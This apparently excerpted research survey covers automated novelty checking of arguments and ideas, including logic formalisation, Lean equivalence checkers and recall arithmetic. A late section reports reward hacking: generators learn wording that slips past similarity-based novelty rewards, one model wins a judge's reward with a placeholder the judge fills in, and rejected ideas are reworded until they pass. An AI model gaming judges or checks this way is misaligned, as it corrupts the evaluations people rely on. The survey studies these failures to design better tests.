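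None of this measures whether the method finds restatements, because a classifier should group two arguments on the same side of a debate even if their premises are entirely different.

When a language model compared whole arguments from the set of 427 doping arguments, it found at least some logical overlap in 98.5% of pairs. The method based on separate statements found overlap in only 7.0%. A novelty checker using the second method would therefore have far fewer candidates to examine, but the test did not measure whether the discarded pairs included any restatements.

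### Looking inside the premises

Propositional logic cannot represent how Singer's two principles are related, because it gives each a single letter. First-order logic can, since it has symbols for things, their properties and the relations between them, as well as ∀ (for every) and ∃ (there is). The strong principle could become:

∀x ∀e [ (Bad(e) ∧ Prevent(x, e) ∧ ¬∃y (Lose(x, y, e) ∧ Comparable(y, e))) → Ought(x, e) ]

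In words, if e is bad, x can prevent it, and x would lose nothing of comparable moral importance by doing so, then x ought to prevent e. The moderate principle has the same form, with VeryBad(e) in place of Bad(e) and Significant(y) in place of Comparable(y, e).

A program needs two more rules to connect the principles: whatever is very bad is bad, and anything comparable in importance to something very bad is morally significant. It can then prove that the strong principle implies the moderate one. It can also show that the moderate one doesn't imply the strong one, by constructing a case like that of the woman with savings for her daughter's university course. She has to give the savings away under the strong principle but not under the moderate one. A checker could then report that the second argument has a weaker premise, which is more useful than a score of 0.6.

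In propositional logic, a program can always decide whether two formulas are equivalent by checking every combination of true and false, which means 2ⁿ cases for n letters. But in 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no procedure can decide for every first-order formula whether it is a logical truth. Equivalence in first-order logic is therefore undecidable too, because a formula is a logical truth exactly when it is equivalent to something trivially true, such as "p or not p".

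If two first-order formulas are equivalent, a systematic search will eventually find a proof, but nobody can say in advance how long it will take. If they are not equivalent, the search may never end unless the program finds a counterexample. Undecidability also rules out a perfect index, because a program that could reduce every formula to one standard form shared by all its equivalents would decide equivalence by comparing those forms.

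These limits seldom matter for an argument with three or four short premises, which a theorem prover may well settle quickly. Writing the right formulas and finding the rules that connect them are harder. Research on mathematics provides evidence about both.

### Checking equivalence in mathematics

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, and its core program checks every proof. Autoformalisation is machine translation from ordinary mathematical prose into such a language. Mathematics suits this kind of translation because most of its terms have agreed definitions, and Mathlib, Lean's main library, supplies many of them. Two translators who write about prime numbers can therefore use the same symbol.

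Lean accepts any well-formed statement, even if it mistranslates the original. *ITPEval* (2026), a benchmark for translation between proof assistants, warns that a translation can pass this check and still express a weaker or different theorem. According to *ProofBridge* (2025), directly measuring whether a Lean theorem matches an English one is unsolved, whereas comparing two Lean theorems is tractable. Researchers therefore often compare a machine translation with a trusted Lean version of the same theorem.

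Comparing formalized arguments still requires a standard of equivalence. One strict standard is definitional equality, under which Lean may only calculate and replace terms with their definitions. Lean can then match 1 + 1 = 2 with 2 = 2, but it treats x + y = z and y + x = z as different statements. The checker in *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) accepts two theorems as equivalent if they pass this test or if a procedure that substitutes equals for equals can connect them. Renaming a variable does not affect the result.

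A looser standard requires only that each statement be provable from the other. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements*, give the extreme example that Lean can prove 1 + 1 = 2 is equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem, because each can be proved without using the other. Necessary truths pose this problem for any test based on truth in the same circumstances. A better prover makes the problem worse because it can prove more unrelated statements equivalent.

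*SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) instead restricts the steps a proof can use. A chain of these steps must turn one statement into the other, and a second chain must lead back. The allowed steps are rearranging the logic, rewriting with an equation or an "if and only if" theorem from the library, changing variables, and weakening a statement, for example by dropping part of it.

BEq+, an earlier checker than SemantEq, looks for a proof in each direction with a fixed set of strategies. On 1,303 pairs of Lean statements, SemantEq's search recognised 65.6% of the equivalent pairs and made no false matches. BEq+ recognised 61.8%, and 95.8% of its matches were correct.

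These figures use labels revised by Li and colleagues, who changed 102 from equivalent to non-equivalent. They reviewed 88 of those pairs because their own programs had failed to match them. With the original labels, recall is 51.4% for SemantEq and 48.8% for BEq+, so the ranking stays the same but the absolute figures are less certain.

Giving the search 8.9 times as much computing time added at most three pairs. Many of the missed pairs need a step the search cannot take, such as constructing a new mathematical object. Li and colleagues therefore had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, write the proofs and used a separate program to audit each step.

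| Method | Recognised, of 407 equivalent pairs | Wrongly matched, of 104 non-equivalent pairs |
|---|---|---|
| BEq+ | 245 (60%) | 2 |
| SemantEq search | 266 (65%) | 0 |
| Language model with audit, best prompt | 330 (81%) | 0 |

When the prompt put no restrictions on the proof, the model proved both directions for 45 of the 104 non-equivalent pairs. Lean accepted these proofs, but the audit rejected all of them.

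Yu and colleagues take a different approach, similar to Amgoud and David's definition. Their checker compares premises with premises and conclusion with conclusion. It combines the premises into one statement, so splitting a sentence in two makes no difference. They tested it on 50 pairs of unrelated provable statements and 50 pairs in which a small edit changed the meaning. BEq+ accepted 94% to 96% of the unrelated pairs as equivalent, and a language-model scorer accepted 42% of the edited pairs. Yu and colleagues' checker accepted none of the 100 pairs.

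Its caution makes it miss many true matches. It recognised only 57% to 59% of the 787 pairs that Yu and colleagues considered equivalent. It rejected about 32%, mostly because the translations arranged their variables or assumptions differently. For the rest, it could not find a proof either way and returned "Inconclusive". A novelty checker should have the same third verdict, because a failed proof search is not evidence that an argument is new.

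In the SemantEq search, the typical pair took two seconds on a laptop, but the average for equivalent pairs was 30.5 seconds. At that average, comparing one statement with 1,000 candidates would take about eight and a half hours. Proofs of equivalence are therefore better suited to the comparison step than to retrieval.

Both methods also depend on material that philosophy lacks. Li and colleagues assume that equations in Mathlib reflect which things mathematicians treat as having the same meaning. Matching the administrative rewording to Singer's essay would require a philosophical library with entries for terms such as "discretionary balance". A few such entries are easy to write by hand, but a library covering all of moral philosophy would need many that philosophers dispute.

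### Translations that follow the wording or the translator's memory

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, Gui, Yang and Shi (2026) tested whether rewording affects a translation. They took 244 competition and course problems with proofs and had language models paraphrase each one in four ways. Seven systems then translated the originals and the paraphrases into Lean. A translation counted as fully correct if Lean accepted it and a language-model judge found both the theorem and the proof faithful to the text.

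Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest system overall, was fully correct on 17.2% to 22.5% of the problems, depending on the wording. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B ranged from 1.2% on the original wording to 12.7% on one paraphrase. A system's output also varies between runs on the same text, but a further test with eight outputs per problem found a small, consistent effect of wording beyond that variation.

These rates are much lower than the 60% to 81% of equivalent pairs that checkers recognised once both statements were in Lean. The gap suggests that translation is often harder than recognising equivalence, though it overstates the difference because Gui and colleagues required a correct proof as well as a correct theorem.

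Gui and colleagues also edited the originals, for example by changing a correct step "2x = 14" to "2x = 16". A faithful translation should keep the error. When the edit changed a number in the proof, Gemini restored the original number in 95.9% of the outputs that contained either the original or the edited one. It usually did so even when the edit was in the theorem itself. The two systems built for this task did better, but still reverted more than half of the number and symbol edits in proofs. The prompts asked for Lean code that compiles, which may have led the models to repair errors.

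A model translating philosophical arguments could make the same kind of mistake. Because Singer's essay is famous, a model that recognises the topic might write down the strong principle when a paper states only the moderate one. Two different arguments would then match perfectly in the formal comparison. A checker could guard against this by having a second model translate the formulas back into English and comparing the result with the paper.

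### One ontological argument, several translations

Philosophers have used computers to check arguments for the existence of God, and their results show how much a person has to decide when translating an argument into a formal language. In the eleventh century, Anselm of Canterbury described God as something than which nothing greater can be thought. He argued that if such a being existed only in the mind, we could think of something greater, so it must exist in reality.

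Paul Oppenheimer and Edward Zalta published a formal version of Anselm's ontological argument in 1991. They read his phrase for God as a definite description, "the thing than which nothing greater can be thought", and used three non-logical premises. In 2011, they reported that Prover9, an automated theorem prover, had derived the same conclusion from just one of the three.

The same philosophers formalised the same passage in both versions. The two versions have the same conclusion but share only one premise out of three, so they score 0.67 on Amgoud and David's measure. Strictly, the 1991 version does not count as an argument under Amgoud and David's definition, because two of its premises are superfluous.

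Other translators make different choices. They can read Anselm's phrase as applying to anything that fits it, rather than to a unique being, and "can be thought" as either a property of things or an operator that expresses possibility. In 2015, Günther Eder and Esther Ramharter compared several reconstructions of the argument, including some in first-order logic, higher-order logic (which can also generalise about properties) and modal logic (which deals with necessity and possibility). A checker that translated Anselm one way and a modern restatement another could easily miss the match.

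A single clause can matter just as much. Kurt Gödel wrote a different ontological argument in notes dated 1970. Dana Scott's version adds one condition to Gödel's definition of essence: a thing must have the property that is its essence. Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo analysed both versions with theorem provers. They verified Scott's version but found that Gödel's axioms contradict one another without the extra condition. Gödel's version therefore fails Amgoud and David's requirement of consistent premises, although a human reader would probably treat the missing condition as a slip and the two versions as the same argument.

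Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo also found that Scott's conclusion follows in the modal logic KB but not in the weaker logic K. Because whether an argument is valid may depend on the rules of inference, choosing a shared formal language also means choosing those rules.

Mathematics has similar cases. As Yu and colleagues point out, "f is a constant function" could mean that all values of f agree, that some value is common to all of them, or that f is identical to a particular constant function. The first two meanings differ if f has no inputs and no possible outputs, since all its values then agree trivially but no common value exists. Mathematicians can settle such a question by agreeing on a definition, but philosophers may disagree about which translation is faithful because they disagree about the argument itself.

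### Paraphrase in controlled English

It takes less work to translate arguments into a controlled language, a restricted form of ordinary English with a limited grammar and a fixed meaning for each word. Software can translate one such language, Attempto Controlled English from the University of Zurich, into first-order logic. A novelty checker could use a looser version by prompting a language model to write one claim per sentence, use only words from a list, and keep every condition and qualification.

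The table shows what the model should produce for three versions of Singer's principle. The paraphrases are inventions.

| Text | Controlled paraphrase |
|---|---|
| Singer's strong principle | If a person can prevent a bad event, and would lose nothing as important as that event, the person ought to prevent it. |
| Administrative rewording | If a person can prevent a bad event, and would lose nothing as important as that event, the person ought to prevent it. |
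| Singer's moderate principle | If a person can prevent a very bad event, and would lose nothing important, the person ought to prevent it. |

Readers can check these sentences without knowing logic. The paraphrases could also help retrieval. If a checker paraphrased every paper in its index the same way, the administrative text and Singer's essay would share their wording, and even BM25 could connect them. Misleading vocabulary would also distort the embeddings less.

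The method works only if the model chooses words consistently. It might write "harm" for one text and "bad event" for another, or drop "very" from the moderate principle. A longer word list preserves more distinctions but gives the model more ways to describe the same claim. The closest evidence comes from Heldring and Torres, whose program also compared short English statements. Their difficulty with large groups suggests that a fixed set of standard sentences would be hard to maintain.

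Greiner-Petter and colleagues' overview of the PAN 2026 plagiarism contest describes an entry with "Semantic Canonization" in its title. The system retrieved candidates with MiniLM, a small embedding model, and reordered them using three signals. Two measured how well individual sentences matched, and the third compared normalised local embedding configurations, meaning patterns among the embeddings of nearby pieces of text. The overview does not mention any translation into logic or standard sentences, though the title might suggest one.

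The entry scored 0.385 on the main set of papers, where BM25 scored 0.553, and 0.349 on the single-step set, where BM25 scored 0.477. These scores are for one combination of embedding methods, so they provide little evidence on whether formal translation or controlled paraphrase would work.

Gui and colleagues' two kinds of change would make a good test of controlled paraphrase. A researcher could reword each of 100 philosophical arguments in five ways and count how often the model returned the same sentences. The researcher could then change one qualification in each argument, such as by replacing "comparable" with "significant", and count how often the paraphrase kept the change. Both tests are needed because a model might do well on the first by discarding qualifications, or on the second by following the author's wording.

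## What a passed check shows when many ideas are generated and filtered

When a system generates many ideas and filters them for novelty, how much to trust a pass depends on both the checker's recall and how many of the ideas were old.

Suppose a system generates 1,000 ideas, and 300 of them restate earlier work. Suppose its checker catches 68.5% of the restatements and wrongly rejects 5% of the new ideas. The 68.5% is GPT-4o's rate with search in Gupta and Pruthi's test, and the 300 and the 5% are made up.

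| | Restatements | New ideas | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Rejected | 205.5 | 35 | 240.5 |
| Passed | 94.5 | 665 | 759.5 |

The checker catches more than two thirds of the restatements, yet about 12% of what passes is still old. In general,

old share of passes = b(1 − r) / [b(1 − r) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

where b is the base rate (the share of generated ideas that are restatements), r is the recall and f is the share of new ideas that the checker wrongly rejects. The next table varies the base rate and keeps f at 5%. It also shows the result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's recall of 51.3%.

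| Base rate | Old share of passes, recall 68.5% | Old share of passes, recall 51.3% | New ideas among rejections, recall 68.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 3% | 58% |
| 10% | 4% | 5% | 40% |
| 30% | 12% | 18% | 15% |
| 50% | 25% | 34% | 7% |
| 80% | 57% | 67% | 2% |

If only 5% of the generated ideas are old, a pass is fairly reliable, but most rejections are mistakes. If 80% are old, most of the ideas that pass are old too. Users rarely know this base rate. It is probably high for a generator that produces arguments about the duty to relieve famine, because philosophers have written on that subject for half a century.

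Gupta and Pruthi's expert study allows a rough estimate of how many restatements a filter catches in use. Of 40 documents that had passed the filter in Si and colleagues' system, source authors confirmed five (12.5%) as one-to-one restatements. The filter discards only about one proposal in 100, so at that rate the 99 that pass would include about 12 restatements. Even if the discarded proposal were also a restatement, the filter would have caught only one in 13, or about 8%. Five documents are a small basis for an estimate, but even if only 4% of the proposals that pass were restatements, the filter's recall would be at most about 20%, far below its recall in the controlled test.

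### Rewording after a rejection

Suppose the generator rewords each rejected idea and resubmits it. If a restatement has a 31.5% chance of passing on each attempt, regardless of earlier attempts, the share of restatements that pass within k attempts is 1 − 0.685ᵏ. The generator also resubmits new ideas that the checker wrongly rejected, and nearly all of them soon pass.

| Attempts allowed | Restatements that pass | Old share of all passes |
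|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 12% |
| 2 | 53% | 19% |
| 3 | 68% | 23% |
| 5 | 85% | 27% |
| 10 | 98% | 30% |

After ten attempts, the ideas that pass the check contain almost the same share of restatements as the original 1,000.

These figures are also illustrative, and real attempts are not independent. Some restatements are easy to catch in any wording, for example because they keep the source's figures. Others come from a source that the search engine doesn't index. Suppose half of the restatements pass 5% of the time and the other half 58% of the time. The average pass rate is still 31.5%, but only 61% pass within five attempts. If each restatement either always passed or always failed, rewording would not help.

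If a checker returns the matching paper, the generator can see which terms to avoid, so later attempts may be more likely to pass than the first. Rewording can also change the argument. If a generator replaces Singer's strong principle with the moderate one to get past a check, the new text no longer restates the strong argument, so a pass may be correct.

### Evasion, selection and training

Zhang and colleagues warn that authors could weaken OpenNovelty's retrieval by using vague terminology or leaving out important connections to prior work. Both are simple ways to hide a source, because vague terms produce vague queries and a search that follows references fails when citations are missing. OpenNovelty's main safeguard is to show readers the retrieved papers and the evidence for each judgement, which makes a poor comparison easier to notice than a missing source.

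Restatements can also pass without any intent to deceive. Suppose half of the 300 restatements keep their source's terms and half use different ones, and the checker catches 90% of the first half and 47% of the second. Overall recall is still 68.5%, but 84% of the restatements that pass use different terms. A second check of the same kind would catch only about 54% of all those that passed, because the first has already removed most of the restatements that keep their source's terms.

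Unlike filtering, reinforcement learning changes the generator itself, making outputs with a high reward more likely. If the reward is a novelty score that responds to wording, the model can learn to produce unusual wording. Yang and colleagues claim that developers already optimise generators against similarity measures that favour variation in vocabulary over differences in structure. Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, warn that automated research systems could optimise for ideas that only look novel.

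### Experiments with novelty as a reward

*Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025) describes a direct case. The model Qwen3-8B proposes an idea, and a search retrieves four related papers. The idea earns the novelty reward if

10 × (1 − average cosine similarity to the four papers) > 5

which means that the average similarity must be below 0.5. New wording alone could move an idea across that line. The average can also hide a very close match. An exact copy of one of the papers has a similarity of 1 to it, and would still earn the reward if its similarity to the other three averaged less than a third.

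Training raised the model's average novelty score from 49.36 to 62.06. In one example, a proposal for predicting RNA structure changed from a standard combination of methods to one with a "dual-branch transformer" and a "differentiable physics engine". The second proposal is more specific, but the experiment included no expert ratings of novelty, so the results don't show whether the ideas became newer or just shared less vocabulary with the retrieved papers.

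In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) gave a model research questions drawn from published papers and rewarded it when its idea matched the paper's own. They rewarded similarity rather than novelty because, they argued, language models detect similarity more reliably. For the evaluation, the trained model wrote ten ideas per question and selected one as the most novel. Experts rated the selected ideas 3.43 out of 5 for novelty, compared with 2.83 for the untrained model.

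The experts rated only the selected ideas, so their scores don't separate the effect of training from the effect of selection. Most of the gain in an automated judge's scores came from training. On questions from one conference, the judge scored the untrained model at 3.77, the trained model at 4.14 and the trained model with selection at 4.28.

Salimi and colleagues also asked the experts to rate LDC, a 2024 system whose developers had used reinforcement learning to align its ideas with human judgements of novelty and feasibility. The experts gave it 2.62 for novelty, lower than the untrained model's score, although the automated judge had preferred LDC on two of three other sets of questions. This suggests that expert and automated ratings can diverge, but the experts covered only 30 questions, and the systems differ in more than their rewards.

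No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a model on a novelty score and compared expert-judged novelty before and after training. In such an experiment, the experts should also look for sources, since reviewers who only rated novelty missed the source of the "resonance graph" proposal.

In one of the failed rewards that Salimi and colleagues describe, the model exploited the judge by writing a placeholder such as "... the answer part ..." instead of an idea. The judge, which had access to the published abstract, filled in the missing idea itself and counted a match. The final judge made no false matches on 177 expert-labelled examples, but a version with the same design recognised only 30% of the true matches. Missing true matches is acceptable when the model is rewarded for a match. In novelty training, where the model is rewarded when the judge finds no match, the same judge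 would reward 70% of the true matches, even though it is given the published idea.

Some scoring rules are designed to limit the effect of wording. *TIGER* (2026) describes training that rewards ideas for matching a particular researcher's taste. The system rewrites each idea neutrally before scoring it, so persuasive wording alone does not raise the reward, and it separately penalises ideas that largely repackage existing work. However, the penalty applies only if the judge recognises the repackaging. The judge also stays fixed during training, so the model being trained could learn which disguises the judge misses.

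*LigBench* (2026), a benchmark for generated ideas, relies more heavily on similarity. Its novelty score gives a weight of 0.7 to dissimilarity from retrieved papers and 0.3 to a language model's estimate of novelty. If both ran from 0 to 1, a restatement with a dissimilarity of 0.8 would score 0.56 even if the model gave it 0.

A reported gain in novelty may also depend on the judge's instructions. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) had six models judge abstracts from ICLR 2026 and ideas written by a language model. In one comparison of paired ideas, GPT-5.4 changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs when it was no longer told that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not. Changing the prompt also moved a stronger generator's share of wins against a weaker one by up to 29 percentage points.

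### A list of sources for an expert

A checker with modest recall can still help if it gives an expert the nearest earlier papers instead of a score. Zhang and colleagues describe OpenNovelty as an aid to retrieval and evidence checking, and want people to make the final decisions. An expert can catch a restatement when the search finds the source but the model misses the match. With GPT-4o, the search found an estimated 77% of the sources. If the expert recognised all of these and rejected no new ideas, 69 of the 300 restatements would pass instead of 94.5, and restatements' share of the passed ideas would fall from 12% to 9%.

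The expert could also find sources that the original search missed by following citations from a near match, or by noticing that another field has a different name for the same problem.

The main drawback is the time a review takes, so the list is most useful near the end of the process. The computer science professor who checked 30 pairs of ideas for Sternlicht and colleagues needed about five hours, or ten minutes per pair. At that rate, reviewing all 760 ideas that passed would take about 127 hours, while reviewing 20 finalists would take a little over three.

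An expert may also trust the list too much. Zhang and colleagues warn that reviewers may treat the system's output as authoritative. Sternlicht and colleagues found a similar problem in language models. One model correctly dismissed an idea as a broad combination of known components when it had no related abstracts, but called the same idea novel when given five.

### A test for reworded arguments

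Testing whether checkers catch reworded arguments requires texts whose wording does not reveal the answer. The following set assumes a source that states only Singer's strong principle. His own essay would be unsuitable because it also states the moderate one.

| Text to check | Wording compared with the source | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The same argument in administrative terms | Different | Match |
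| The argument from the moderate principle | Almost the same | No match |
| An original argument about aid in Singer's vocabulary | Similar | No match |
| An original argument about aid in administrative terms | Different | No match |

A checker should get credit for the first two texts only if it judges both correctly. A checker that relied on wording would then score zero, as would one that called everything a match. Random guessing would score 25%.

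The test should hide the sources among millions of other texts and include obscure or recent sources that a model is unlikely to remember. A textbook summary of a well-known argument is also a valid match, so the answer key must list such texts. An original argument has no match, so experts would have to look for earlier versions before labeling an argument new.

Retrieval and comparison need separate scores. For retrieval, the tester can count how many sources appear among the first 10, 100 and 1,000 results. For comparison, the checker should receive the source together with several related papers, because a source is too easy to recognize when it is shown alone. Estimating a false alarm rate of about 5% to within two percentage points would require roughly 450 texts that match nothing.

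People, or models unrelated to the checker's, should write the rewordings, so that no checker has the advantage of judging its own, as GPT-4o did. In a further test, a generator could reword each rejected text up to five times. This would measure how often repeated attempts succeed, instead of assuming that the attempts are independent. Experts would need to confirm after each round of rewording that the argument was still the same.

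At least two experts should compare every pair premise by premise, and the results should include how often they agree, with disputed pairs kept separate. Agreement between humans should also be measured the same way as agreement between humans and an automated judge. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between their automated judge and the average human rating of novelty against the supplied papers, compared with 0.42 between individual raters. But an average is less noisy than one person's ratings, so a fourth person who agreed with the three raters as well as they agreed with each other would correlate at about 0.54 with their average. *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026) acknowledges the same mismatch in its own comparison, where the judge correlated with combined expert scores at 0.36 to 0.43.

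Existing benchmarks each cover part of this design.

| Benchmark | Known sources or rewordings | Different content in similar words | Sources hidden in a large collection | False alarms counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Pruthi | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| PAN 2026 | Yes, mostly blends of several sources | No | Yes, 100,000 articles | No |
| StructSim's idea triples | Yes | Yes | No | Not separately |
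| Liu and Zhai | Yes | No | No, about 1,500 papers per topic | No |
| Sternlicht and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes, against reviewers' labels |

None of the five covers philosophical arguments. RINoBench also has no known restatements, and it covers only machine learning ideas, a limitation that *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) acknowledges in its own use of the benchmark.

Liu and Zhai tested whether a paper's novelty score falls when they add a copy or paraphrase of it to the earlier work. Two embedding methods passed this test almost perfectly, so embeddings can recognise an ordinary paraphrase within a small collection on one topic. When Liu and Zhai instead scattered a quarter of a paper's claims across other papers, the scores fell in only 66% and 53% of cases.

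Their results also show why agreement with reviewers cannot replace known sources. RAG-Novelty, Lin and colleagues' retrieval method, had a correlation of 0.69 with reviewers' ratings of technical novelty. The correlation was still 0.68 when Liu and Zhai replaced each paper's related-work summary with that of another paper chosen at random. The method also failed to recognise an exact copy of the paper among the earlier work.
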